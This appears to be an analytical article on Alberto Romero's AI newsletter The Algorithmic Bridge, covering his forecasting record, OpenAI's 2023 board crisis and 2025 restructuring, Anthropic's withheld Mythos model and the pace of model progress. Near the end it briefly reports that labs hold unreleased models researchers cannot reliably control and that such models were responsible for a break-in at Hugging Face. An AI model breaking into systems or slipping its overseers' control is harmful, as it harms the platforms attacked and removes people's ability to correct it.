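# The Algorithmic Bridge on OpenAI, its rivals and the pace of AI progress

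## The newsletter, its author and how he judges AI companies

The Algorithmic Bridge is a Substack newsletter about artificial intelligence by the Spanish writer Alberto Romero. He launched it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, because his friends and family knew almost nothing about AI. In his first post, he called the AI systems of the day "dumb", good at finding patterns and little else. A year later, in *Year One*, he called his position "anti-hype" and promised more optimism. Much of his writing is about three companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, which makes the Gemini models; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes Claude.

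Romero has an aerospace engineering degree that he never used. He introduced himself in *OpenAI Is in Trouble (For Real This Time)* (2025) as "a writer who once tried to be an engineer", and in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model]* (2025) he admitted that he is not a good coder. According to the podcast Data Stand-UP!, he spent three years as a machine-learning engineer, and an author note at KDnuggets lists him as an analyst at the firm CambrianAI. He wrote on Medium for a year and a half before he moved to Substack. In October 2023 he told readers of The Algorithmic Bridge that he had arrived there little known, with 700 subscribers. He works alone and full time, mostly from what labs, reporters and other analysts publish.

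Readers fund the newsletter entirely. On its about page, which he signs Alberto, he rules out ads, sponsors and partnerships. The page lists a price of $10 a month or $100 a year, double the launch price. The Algorithmic Bridge had 26,000 subscribers in June 2024, of whom 1,140 paid. By May 2025, when he announced his *Three-Year Birthday Offer*, the total had reached 37,000 and he could live on the income.

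Doing without sponsors removes one conflict of interest, but Romero still has an incentive to please his subscribers. He gained 160 paying readers in 2024, down from 830 the year before. In his end-of-year post at The Algorithmic Bridge (2024), he called 2024 his "audience capture year", meaning that he had started to write what he thought subscribers wanted. His most liked article that year was a rant about how much people hate generative AI. He concluded that people want to hear their own beliefs echoed back.

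The posts include long essays, the longest a 14,000-word piece on GPT-5, and quick reactions to launches, such as a December 2024 piece on OpenAI's o3 that became his most viewed of the year. He also writes how-to guides, some satire and a yearly list of predictions. His weekly news review used to be a loose mix of items. *Weekly Top Picks #98* (2025), for example, goes from Anthropic's next model to the end of AI safety. He dropped the review around the summer of 2025 and brought it back with *Weekly Top Picks #111* (2026), now in seven fixed categories.

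About half the newsletter's posts are free. Of the six other posts Romero listed in *Weekly Top Picks #119* (2026), three were open to everyone, and the one about a lab, "Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore", was for subscribers. The paywall often falls in the middle of an argument. The free part of the GPT-5 essay ends just before he estimates the model's size, and that of a November 2025 list of five reasons OpenAI could fail ends one sentence into the fifth.

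### The terms his arguments rest on

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, mainly the three named above. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition mattered commercially because, as Romero explained in January 2025, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded anything that OpenAI's board declared to be AGI. He added that the two companies had privately agreed on a second test, a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The year before, he had dismissed AGI as too vague to be a useful guide to what OpenAI will build.

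Labs build a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot, a reasoner, or an agent that carries out tasks over many steps.

Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow in pre-training. The error follows a power law: each tenfold increase cuts the reducible part by about the same proportion, so equal gains require ever larger increases. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and outside estimates put GPT-4 near 1.8 trillion. Another tenfold increase would give about 18 trillion, a figure Romero considered for GPT-5. But the laws only cover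 error in predicting text, so they can't be used to predict which new skills a given drop in error will bring.

A lab can also use computing power later, while the model works on an answer, which is called test-time compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 depend on it because their makers train them to work through a problem at length before replying. Finally, distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability and costs far less to run, which matters a lot to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

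### How he reaches a judgement

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Romero called himself "half blogger-half analyst" in *Three Interesting Predictions on How the OpenAI Crisis Will Impact the Future of AI*. He promised to use only confirmed information but still asked readers to take the analysis with "a huge grain of salt". This mixture is typical of his work, which draws on a range of evidence.

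Benchmarks, shared sets of test questions on which anyone can compare models, are the most solid part of his evidence. In *Google Is Winning on Every AI Front* (2025), Romero ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first in the world based on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), the AIME mathematics competition and LMArena, among others. Such tests can show that one model beats another on the same questions, but they show much less about ordinary work. Romero has written about the limits of benchmarks himself. In *GPT-5* (2024), he asked what it would mean for GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, which Altman said he expected. GPT-4 already scored so high on the usual tests that there was little room left to improve. On the hardest tests, the older models had scored so low that an equal jump would look feeble. Nobody could be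 sure that the answers to exams written for humans weren't in the training data.

He also uses benchmarks to temper claims about AI progress. In *Weekly Top Picks #120* (2026), he countered talk of AGI by noting that the best models scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The scores prove a gap, but they don't establish how much it matters outside the test.

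Romero also considers what users say. Gemini 2.5's scores matched what he was hearing from "vibes checks, high-taste testers, and firsthand testimonials", and he took the agreement as confirmation. That confirmation is slightly weaker than it looks, because one of his benchmarks, LMArena, already measures users' impressions by having them vote between anonymous answers. Early users do notice things that tests miss, but they are self-selected, and they react to the whole product rather than the model alone. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, tied the anger over GPT-5 to its router, the component that decides which model handles each query. Someone who got a poor reply couldn't tell whether the best model was bad or the router hadn't used it. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) also noted that public opinion about who leads swings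 with the latest flashy release, while executives at all three labs increasingly described the race as neck-and-neck.

Press leaks can reveal work that a lab has not announced, but they are poor on dates. In March 2024 Business Insider cited two people familiar with OpenAI who expected GPT-5 around the middle of the year; a day earlier Altman had said in an interview that he didn't know when it would come. Romero made his own estimate from the GPT-4 timeline. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and reached the public, inside Microsoft's Bing, in February 2023, which suggested about six months of safety work. Since GPT-5 was still in training in March 2024, he took October as the earliest plausible date and bet on the period just after the US election in November. When The Verge then reported a December release, Romero reminded readers of his bet in *15 Things I Think About GPT-5* (2024),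 though Altman was calling the report "fake news". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The leakers may well have described a real plan that later changed. Romero had allowed for this in April, when he pointed out that a version number is a placeholder until the lab decides that a model is good enough for it.

Rumors also come to seem more certain as they spread. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes one example from August 2026. Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had finished training a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. AI news accounts soon shared the theory with siren emojis.

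Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, also supplied the key evidence for Romero's boldest inference, that OpenAI had built GPT-5, kept it internal and used it to teach smaller models. He argued this in the January 2025 essay *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, where he concluded that OpenAI had done the same thing as Anthropic. People had expected Anthropic to release a large model, Claude Opus 3.5, in the autumn of 2024, but it released an improved version of its mid-sized model, Sonnet, instead. Bloomberg reported that Opus 3.5 was better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost called for. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for Sonnet. The Wall Street Journal had described GPT-5 in terms very close to Bloomberg's on Opus. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters,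 far fewer than GPT-4, and thought that OpenAI had probably distilled it from a larger model.

This kind of reasoning can reach conclusions that no insider would state on the record, and a reader can check every step. But it can't rule out more ordinary explanations that fit the same facts. If GPT-5 had disappointed and OpenAI was still trying to fix it, the public evidence would have looked much the same. A commenter under the essay also objected that Anthropic could have released Opus at a higher price and still made money. Romero called the theory "pure speculation" in his second paragraph. Later that year, in another essay, *GPT-5*, he wrote that the big model meant to be GPT-5 had fallen short and that OpenAI had released it as GPT-4.5.

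Romero is usually this open about what information he does and doesn't have. When he previewed his 2024 essay at The Algorithmic Bridge, he said that he was leaking nothing and that the value lay in the overall analysis, and he labeled its last part "informed speculation". His titles and subtitles, however, tend to claim more than the essays do. The subtitle of the Google essay gives OpenAI and Anthropic no chance, but by the last line Google's victory is "my bet on who's most likely to win". *You Have No Idea How Screwed OpenAI Is* (2025) lists reasons why the company "could fail". Under the July 2025 headline about OpenAI being in trouble "for real", Romero rejects the claim that OpenAI is dead and notes that it had lost about ten people out of more than 3,000. He has been defending such headlines since *Algorithms Know You. Soon, They Could Hack You* (2022), which opens with "That headline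 isn't intended to scare you."

It is fair to judge him by the body text, but his essays sometimes become less cautious as they go on. The January 2025 piece ends with an image of the labs waving goodbye from the stratosphere and the remark that an eventual release of GPT-5 would be "barely relevant". That remark makes the theory hard to refute. Nonsubscribers may also see only the bold claim. In his Algorithmic Bridge reaction to the GPT-5 launch, the free text stops right after the heading "OpenAI has better models hidden in the basement".

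### The yearly predictions

Every December since 2022, Romero has published predictions for the coming year and graded the previous set. *Top 7 AI Predictions for 2023* (2022), the first set, shows only one prediction outside the paywall, which is that OpenAI would release GPT-4 in 2023 and that it would cause less of a sensation than ChatGPT. He warned that a hit rate would be hard to quantify. A year later, in *Top 7 AI Predictions for 2024*, he judged the results "pretty good" for a first attempt.

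The seven predictions for 2024 were that OpenAI would release a small but powerful model, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever would leave for a competitor, benchmarks would lose their authority, open-source models would catch up with GPT-4, models would become very cheap to run, ChatGPT would stay unchallenged, and a small model built on something other than the transformer (the standard design) would match the best small transformers. Sutskever left in 2024 to found a rival company. The newsletter's author grades his own predictions, so he decides whether that counts as leaving "for a competitor".

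The list grew to twenty with *20 Predictions For AI in 2025* (2024). Two of the predictions use a recurring distinction in his work between the ceiling of a model's capabilities (the hardest tasks it can do) and the floor (the easy tasks it still fails at).

| Kind of claim | Romero's predictions for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Something will not happen, or will not change | No collapse in AI investment; no mass unemployment from AI; no perfect score on the ARC-AGI or FrontierMath benchmarks; models still make factual errors no human would; the floor stays mostly where it is |
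| Research and capabilities | Test-time compute scaling works, but only in formalizable areas such as math and coding; leading research moves beyond purely pre-trained language models; the ceiling in math, coding and science rises past the best humans |
| Companies and products | OpenAI comes to resemble Google more than DeepMind; its revenue shifts toward businesses; Google buys, hires away or kills the startups Magic or Perplexity; people broadly regard Google and DeepMind as the leaders by year's end; a big lab puts ads in its products; some AI product costs over $2,000 a month; someone makes $1 million by following a strategy from an o-series model |
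| Money, politics and culture | The generative AI bubble pops and leaves a few winners; the US government starts a national security project centered on AGI; rivalry between states crowds out talk of existential risk; a major news outlet puts China level with the US on most fronts; an AI-generated film wins an award |

His full scoring of this list is behind the paywall of *20 Predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), along with all twenty new predictions. Romero publicly graded one prediction early, in April 2025, when he wrote that he had predicted Google would "come out on top" by the end of the year and that it had already happened. His original prediction was that people would broadly consider Google the leader, which is a claim about reputation. That prediction held up well, since Axios reported that many saw Google as having pulled ahead in late 2025.

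In the free introduction to the 2026 list, Romero says that his track record is "not bad", that he tends to prefer "safer predictions", and that he will be more specific from now on. His preference for safe predictions makes a good score weaker evidence of skill. Five of the twenty predictions for 2025 were that something would not happen or would not change, and some of those had very generous terms. For example, a benchmark counts as unsolved if a single question defeats every model. If fifteen items on such a list each had a 90% chance of coming true and the other five had a 50% chance, someone with no special insight should expect to get sixteen right. To tell skill from caution, a reader would need either Romero's probability for each item, in order to penalize confident misses more than hesitant ones, or another forecaster's answers to the same questions, and his public list for 2025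 includes neither.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel on January 1, 2018, and promised to review the same list in public every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2024 January 01* (Brooks, 2024) is his sixth update. A fixed list stops the forecaster from dropping the questions that are going badly. Romero starts a new list each December, so readers have to piece together his longer-running positions from his essays.

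Those positions mainly concern whether a lab's stated mission can withstand pressure from its investors, how fast the models are improving, and which company is ahead.

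## Whether a lab's mission can withstand its investors

Romero argued in November 2023 that no AI lab can hold to its mission against the interests of its funders. He wrote this the weekend after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and his argument is based on the unusual way OpenAI had tried to protect itself from its investors.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it announced that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". It said that building a product to cover the costs would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI also created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft pledged $1 billion.

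A board of directors ran OpenAI's non-profit. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the non-profit wholly owned a management company that controlled the for-profit, where Microsoft held a minority economic interest. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the non-profit. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to humanity, not to the investors. It would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's license excluded AGI, so Microsoft could pay for much of the work on it and have no right to the result.

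On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Greg Brockman, the chairman, resigned the same day. On Saturday employees and investors pushed for Altman's return, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, leading the talks. The board refused on Sunday and appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research division at Microsoft. About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned. The letter eventually had 745 signatures, including Sutskever's. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and of the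 four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo remained on the board.

### Romero's argument

Romero (2023), in *The OpenAI Drama Confirms an Open Secret*, published his reading on the Sunday. It comes down to three claims:

1. Building AGI takes many billions of dollars, for computing power and engineering talent.
2. Whoever supplies the money gains power over the lab, however cleverly the lab has arranged its governance.
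3. AGI will therefore "always be subjected to the interests of the people who pay for it".

He said none of this surprised him, but nobody had had concrete evidence until then that it applied to OpenAI. He thought the structure was "rather ingenious" but saw one conflict in it. The for-profit side might decide that raising any amount of money was essential to reaching AGI, while the board might decide that depending on such powerful investors had become a danger to humanity. On what would happen then, he wrote, "Well, now we know," and the free text ends there. Following the journalist Jeremy Kahn, he extended the point to DeepMind and Anthropic.

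When Romero wrote the essay, Altman seemed to be on his way back. After the talks failed, Romero added a note that Altman was going to Microsoft and that the arguments were still valid. They fit both outcomes, because the investors would get their chief executive back if Altman returned, and Microsoft would get him and probably much of the staff if he left. But Romero would have been wrong if the board had fired Altman, the staff had stayed and Microsoft had kept paying, which was a real possibility on Friday evening.

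His analysis the next day at The Algorithmic Bridge focused more on events, and some of it was soon out of date. He called Nadella's hiring of Altman "a brilliant business move" and asked whether Microsoft had in effect acquired OpenAI for free. He also cited a report by The Verge that the move wasn't final, and within two days it was off. In an update after Altman's return, he expected the new board to grow and to give Microsoft at least one seat. The board did grow in March 2024, when OpenAI added Altman and three other directors. But those three had led the Gates Foundation, a Sony company and Instacart, and none of the directors listed in OpenAI's *Our structure* represents Microsoft.

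Microsoft had no board vote on November 17 either. Its leverage came from assuring everyone at OpenAI of a job, which the employees cited in their letter. Without that assurance, a threat by nearly the whole company to resign would have been much easier for the board to wait out.

### Whether the board fell over money at all

A more ordinary explanation of that week is that the directors fired a popular chief executive, wouldn't explain why, and lost the staff's support. On this reading, they objected to how Altman behaved, and the conflict Romero sees between mission and money played little part.

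The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but in a hurry, without warning the people most affected or hearing Altman's side. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". An obvious weakness of the review is that a committee of the replacement board commissioned it. Still, WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, which suggests that the review was not written to please Altman.

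More details emerged later in sworn testimony for a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit origins. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions. That partly explains the haste. Sutskever also said that the board was inexperienced and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

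He repeated the main accusation at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner testified by video that there had been no single cause. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a pattern of behavior related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

All this counts against Romero's "now we know", since there is no good evidence that the directors fired Altman for raising too much money. But the rival reading doesn't refute his second claim, about the power of those who pay. Resistance to oversight matters more at a company whose only protection against investors is its board, because directors can't defend a mission without the information they need. Money was also at stake in the staff revolt, because employees owned shares and the firing had put at risk a stock sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.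 Nobody can say how many signed out of loyalty, to protect their shares, or because they thought the board was wrecking the company. Sutskever said under oath that he wasn't worried about his own equity.

Romero himself moved toward the explanation based on Altman's character. In June 2025, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *‘The Gentle Singularity’ If Sam Altman Were Candid*, he had OpenAI's o3 model search an essay by Altman for hidden meanings, and warned that with Altman "we can never let our guard down". That November, Romero discussed Sutskever's deposition and made Altman's "non-consistent candidness" one of his five reasons why OpenAI could fail. He cited the memo alongside the board's 2023 statement and critical remarks from former colleagues, including Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer. He didn't mention the memo's weakness, which was that most of its screenshots came from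 Murati and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

If the problem was Altman, as one of Romero's two explanations holds, a more candid chief executive might have kept OpenAI to its mission. Romero's other explanation, from 2023, is that the problem was capital, in which case it would not have mattered much who ran the company.

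Musk's lawsuit could have put the question of the mission to a jury, but after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that he had sued too late, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, although the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reported.

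### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring is better evidence on Romero's argument than the crisis was. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) proposed a new structure, arguing that a successful for-profit would leave the non-profit better funded. Under that plan, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, would run the business, and the non-profit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, took almost a year to agree not to object, and extracted 20 concessions first.

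Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the plan, compares the old structure with the proposal and the result:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit's control | Full, down to management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can remove them; approves safety and security decisions |
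| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19%, no profits above a cap | 26%, no profits above a cap, possible extra shares later |

Investors openly pushed for the change. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made $22.5 billion of funding contingent on the restructuring, which OpenAI then completed. This is very direct evidence for Romero's second claim.

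The "always" in his third claim is harder to defend. Two state officials with no money in OpenAI made it keep protections it had proposed to drop. A safety committee of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), could therefore say in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit "remains in control".

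How effective that control is depends on people who serve both the Foundation and the company. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and a second was due to leave the company's board within a year. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The Foundation is now a large investor itself, with a stake worth about $130 billion at closing, and it gets more shares if the stock rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. Romero's 2023 argument assumed that the mission's guardian and the investors were separate, but OpenAI has since partly merged them.

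The rule that kept AGI out of Microsoft's hands did not last. It was already weaker in 2023 than Romero knew, because a private test set that year counted systems as AGI only if they could generate $100 billion in profits. The Information revealed the test a year later. The sum was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to earn. Under the October 2025 agreement, described by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use. Those questions hardly mattered after April 2026, when the companies amended the deal again and made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology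 progress". Willison concluded from this change that the AGI clause was dead.

Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, judged that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. Microsoft also made some, including giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and, in April 2026, the exclusivity of its license. So no single investor got everything it might have wanted. But the contracts no longer contain the promise that humanity's representatives would decide what to do with AGI, which was the part of the old structure that most directly contradicted Romero.

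### From "the real leader on safety" to "you can't trust Anthropic"

For a while Romero treated Anthropic as the exception. In July 2025 Altman said it would be many months before OpenAI released a model able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Writing in August, Romero saw this as an attempt to look responsible. He wrote that nobody believed OpenAI put safety first, and that this was why many of its former employees had gone to Anthropic, "the real leader on safety". In November he wondered how much of Anthropic's success came from the "more trustworthy demeanor" of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He didn't mention Anthropic's investors or governance in either remark, although his 2023 theory covered Anthropic by name.

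On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, calls it the company's "most capable frontier model to date". Anthropic would not release it to the public, citing cybersecurity. It said the model had turned up thousands of serious security flaws, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for the economy, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave access to a coalition called Project Glasswing, which includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so its members could find and fix flaws before someone else's model found them.

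Romero's first response, *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (2026), was fairly sympathetic. He compared Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos to OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in 2019, but wrote that OpenAI had held back because it didn't know what its model could do, while Anthropic did so because it knew exactly. He called Mythos a "nuke for code", pointed out that Anthropic was leaving "a ton of money on the table", and asked whether readers had really expected to get near-AGI models on a monthly subscription. He said he was taking no side.

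Eight days later, Romero (2026) responded to the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore*. The model beat its predecessor on 12 of the 14 benchmarks Anthropic published. Anthropic's chart also included Mythos Preview, which beat Opus 4.7 on all 11 benchmarks the two shared. "Mythos is better than Opus 4.7," he wrote, "but not for you." He announced that "the non-democratic era of AI" had started and that the industry no longer needed ordinary users. A later heading reads "'AI' stands for 'appeasing investors'", but the free text ends before he explains either claim.

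The new fact in the readable part is a chart, and nothing there casts doubt on the cybersecurity reasons he had found persuasive the week before. The heading about investors fits badly with his earlier point about forgone revenue, since a company that simply obeyed its funders would presumably have sold the model. He could answer that Anthropic was courting richer customers than its subscribers. Amazon and Google, both Glasswing partners, are also major investors in Anthropic, so some of the companies that funded Mythos got to use it first. That could be a sign of investor influence, but a coalition to fix the world's most widely used software would have to include those two whoever had funded the model.

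The claim was too strong as a forecast about access. Anthropic later released its Claude Fable models to the public, and by November 2026 Fable 5.2 was among the strongest models anyone could use. Anthropic was still competing for ordinary customers, and they were getting better models.

He was more accurate about the gap between the models labs have and the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but neither company disputed the gap in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said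 that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The second point is supported by that year's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for which unreleased models were responsible.

These employees described nearly the opposite motive from the one in Romero's heading. They wanted to withhold the models because researchers had no reliable way to control them, and they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. On their account, investor pressure pushes companies to release models. Anthropic has also gone public since Romero wrote, so it has many more shareholders to answer to.

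But his complaint about democracy applies whatever the motive. Some of Mills's sources favored a solution in which the labs would keep their best models to themselves and offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. Even if a lab chose this for entirely good reasons, the public would have no say in it.

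## How fast the models are improving

Labs keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders have to judge progress mostly from the ones they release. Romero has done this launch by launch since late 2022. His estimate of the pace has risen and fallen with the releases, but for years he consistently held that models improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones.

### From ChatGPT to o3

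Days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The Algorithmic Bridge's *ChatGPT Is the World's Best Chatbot* (2022) praised it highly but called it "just GPT-3 on steroids". ChatGPT still made things up, and Romero thought it couldn't reason. The more lasting part of the post is about testing. The blogger Gwern had pointed out that prompting can prove that a model has some knowledge but never that it lacks it, because a better prompt might have worked. Romero had the opposite worry, that testers might run out of ways to make a model fail while it still had serious flaws, and that everyone would then trust it.

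GPT-4 came roughly when he expected. In *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* (2022), he reported that several sources said it would arrive between December and February. Microsoft's Bing was using it by early February, and OpenAI announced it in March 2023. The next day, in *GPT-4 in 10 Keys* (2023), he called it the first good multimodal language model, meaning one that works with images as well as text.

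OpenAI's secrecy bothered him. Its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. In *How OpenAI Fooled Us All*, a 2023 satire at The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI launches GPT-7, declares that it is AGI based on "a few internal tests", and gives nobody the means to check. The satire was fair, because outsiders have had to estimate even basic facts such as a model's size since GPT-4.

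In *ChatGPT Killed the Old AI* (August 2023), Romero wrote that the obstacles to further progress included a shortage of chips and the lack of substantial improvements to the algorithms since the transformer in 2017.

Thirteen months later he thought OpenAI had done it. *OpenAI o1* (2024) announces "a new paradigm". Earlier chatbots spent about as much computing power on two plus two as on the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to write out a chain of thought before answering. It learned to break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach, and it could spend longer on harder questions.

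Romero's main evidence was a pair of OpenAI graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam. One plots accuracy against the computing power used in training, the other against the computing power used to answer. Both rise in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points. Romero took the first graph to represent pre-training and concluded that thinking time could substitute for a larger model. But OpenAI, in a passage he quotes further down, describes the extra training as reinforcement learning, so neither graph shows the effect of more pre-training.

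He was excited about the scores, which put o1 level with the top 500 students in the US on AIME. He also collected failures of the preview version, which sometimes counted two Rs in "strawberry" and ranked 9.11 above 9.9. "Preview or not, an AI that can reason shouldn't make these errors," he wrote.

OpenAI demonstrated o3 that December. In *8 Insights to Make Sense of OpenAI o3* (2024), Romero wrote that only two AI breakthroughs had surprised him as much: AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in 2016, and GPT-3 in 2020. He warned that nobody would know whether the demonstration was faithful until independent testers had the model. The warning was good, but he forgot it when o3 came out, and in *OpenAI o3 and o4-Mini Are More Impressive Than I Expected* (2025) he credited OpenAI with having "leveled up" the model since December. By August he was writing that the released o3 was worse than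 the December one and scored lower on the ARC-AGI puzzles, because it had lost much of its ability when OpenAI turned it into a chatbot.

Romero was also impressed that the released o3 could search the web, run code and examine images while reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, but Romero disagreed because "no AGI is this dumb at times".

### What he expected of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, nine months later than Romero had bet. GPT-4.5, which he had expected in the summer of 2024, came out in February 2025. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI said publicly, and accurately, that it would release nothing called GPT-5 that year. Romero replied that "we don't care about what OpenAI says", since the company would deny the story even if it were true.

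A few days before the launch, Romero set out what he expected and why. He began with GPT-4.5, which most people considered a flop. He agreed that it had failed commercially, but not technically. It was slow, expensive to train and run, and didn't top the benchmarks, and OpenAI had just withdrawn it from its service for developers. Drawing on reporting by The Information, he explained that OpenAI had wanted a single large model with broad knowledge, o3's reasoning and a chatbot's conversational style. It couldn't combine them, so it released the large model without the reasoning as GPT-4.5. Romero attributed this to what he called "an amazing discovery", that a reasoning model works best in its own private shorthand and gets worse when it has to use human language.

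This reading is generous, and he partly retracts it when he calls GPT-4.5 "the by-product of a technical failure". Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, was blunter in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* He believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

Romero's second point was that scaling continued, but labs had shifted their focus from larger base models to reasoning. Larger base models still got better, but each increase in size helped less. He said this was because labs had used up the easy internet data, the transformer had limits, and chips and electricity were short. He conceded that jumps like those from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 might never happen again. Reasoning improved fastest in math and coding because a program can check the answer and reward the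 model. No similar check existed for writing or general knowledge. The Information reported that OpenAI was trying to build a "universal verifier" to fill that gap.

Third, he predicted that GPT-5 would be better than earlier models at its best, in ways only experts would notice, but barely better at its worst. It would still make too many things up, its agents would still fail on unusual cases, and ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 would "go unsolved". He therefore expected GPT-5 to disappoint people even though it would be a good model.

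### Why GPT-5 needed less training than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) quantifies the shift Romero described. Until 2024, most labs used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a lab that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million.

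Epoch says OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Experiments on large models are slow and expensive, good post-training data takes a while to collect, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, which became GPT-5.

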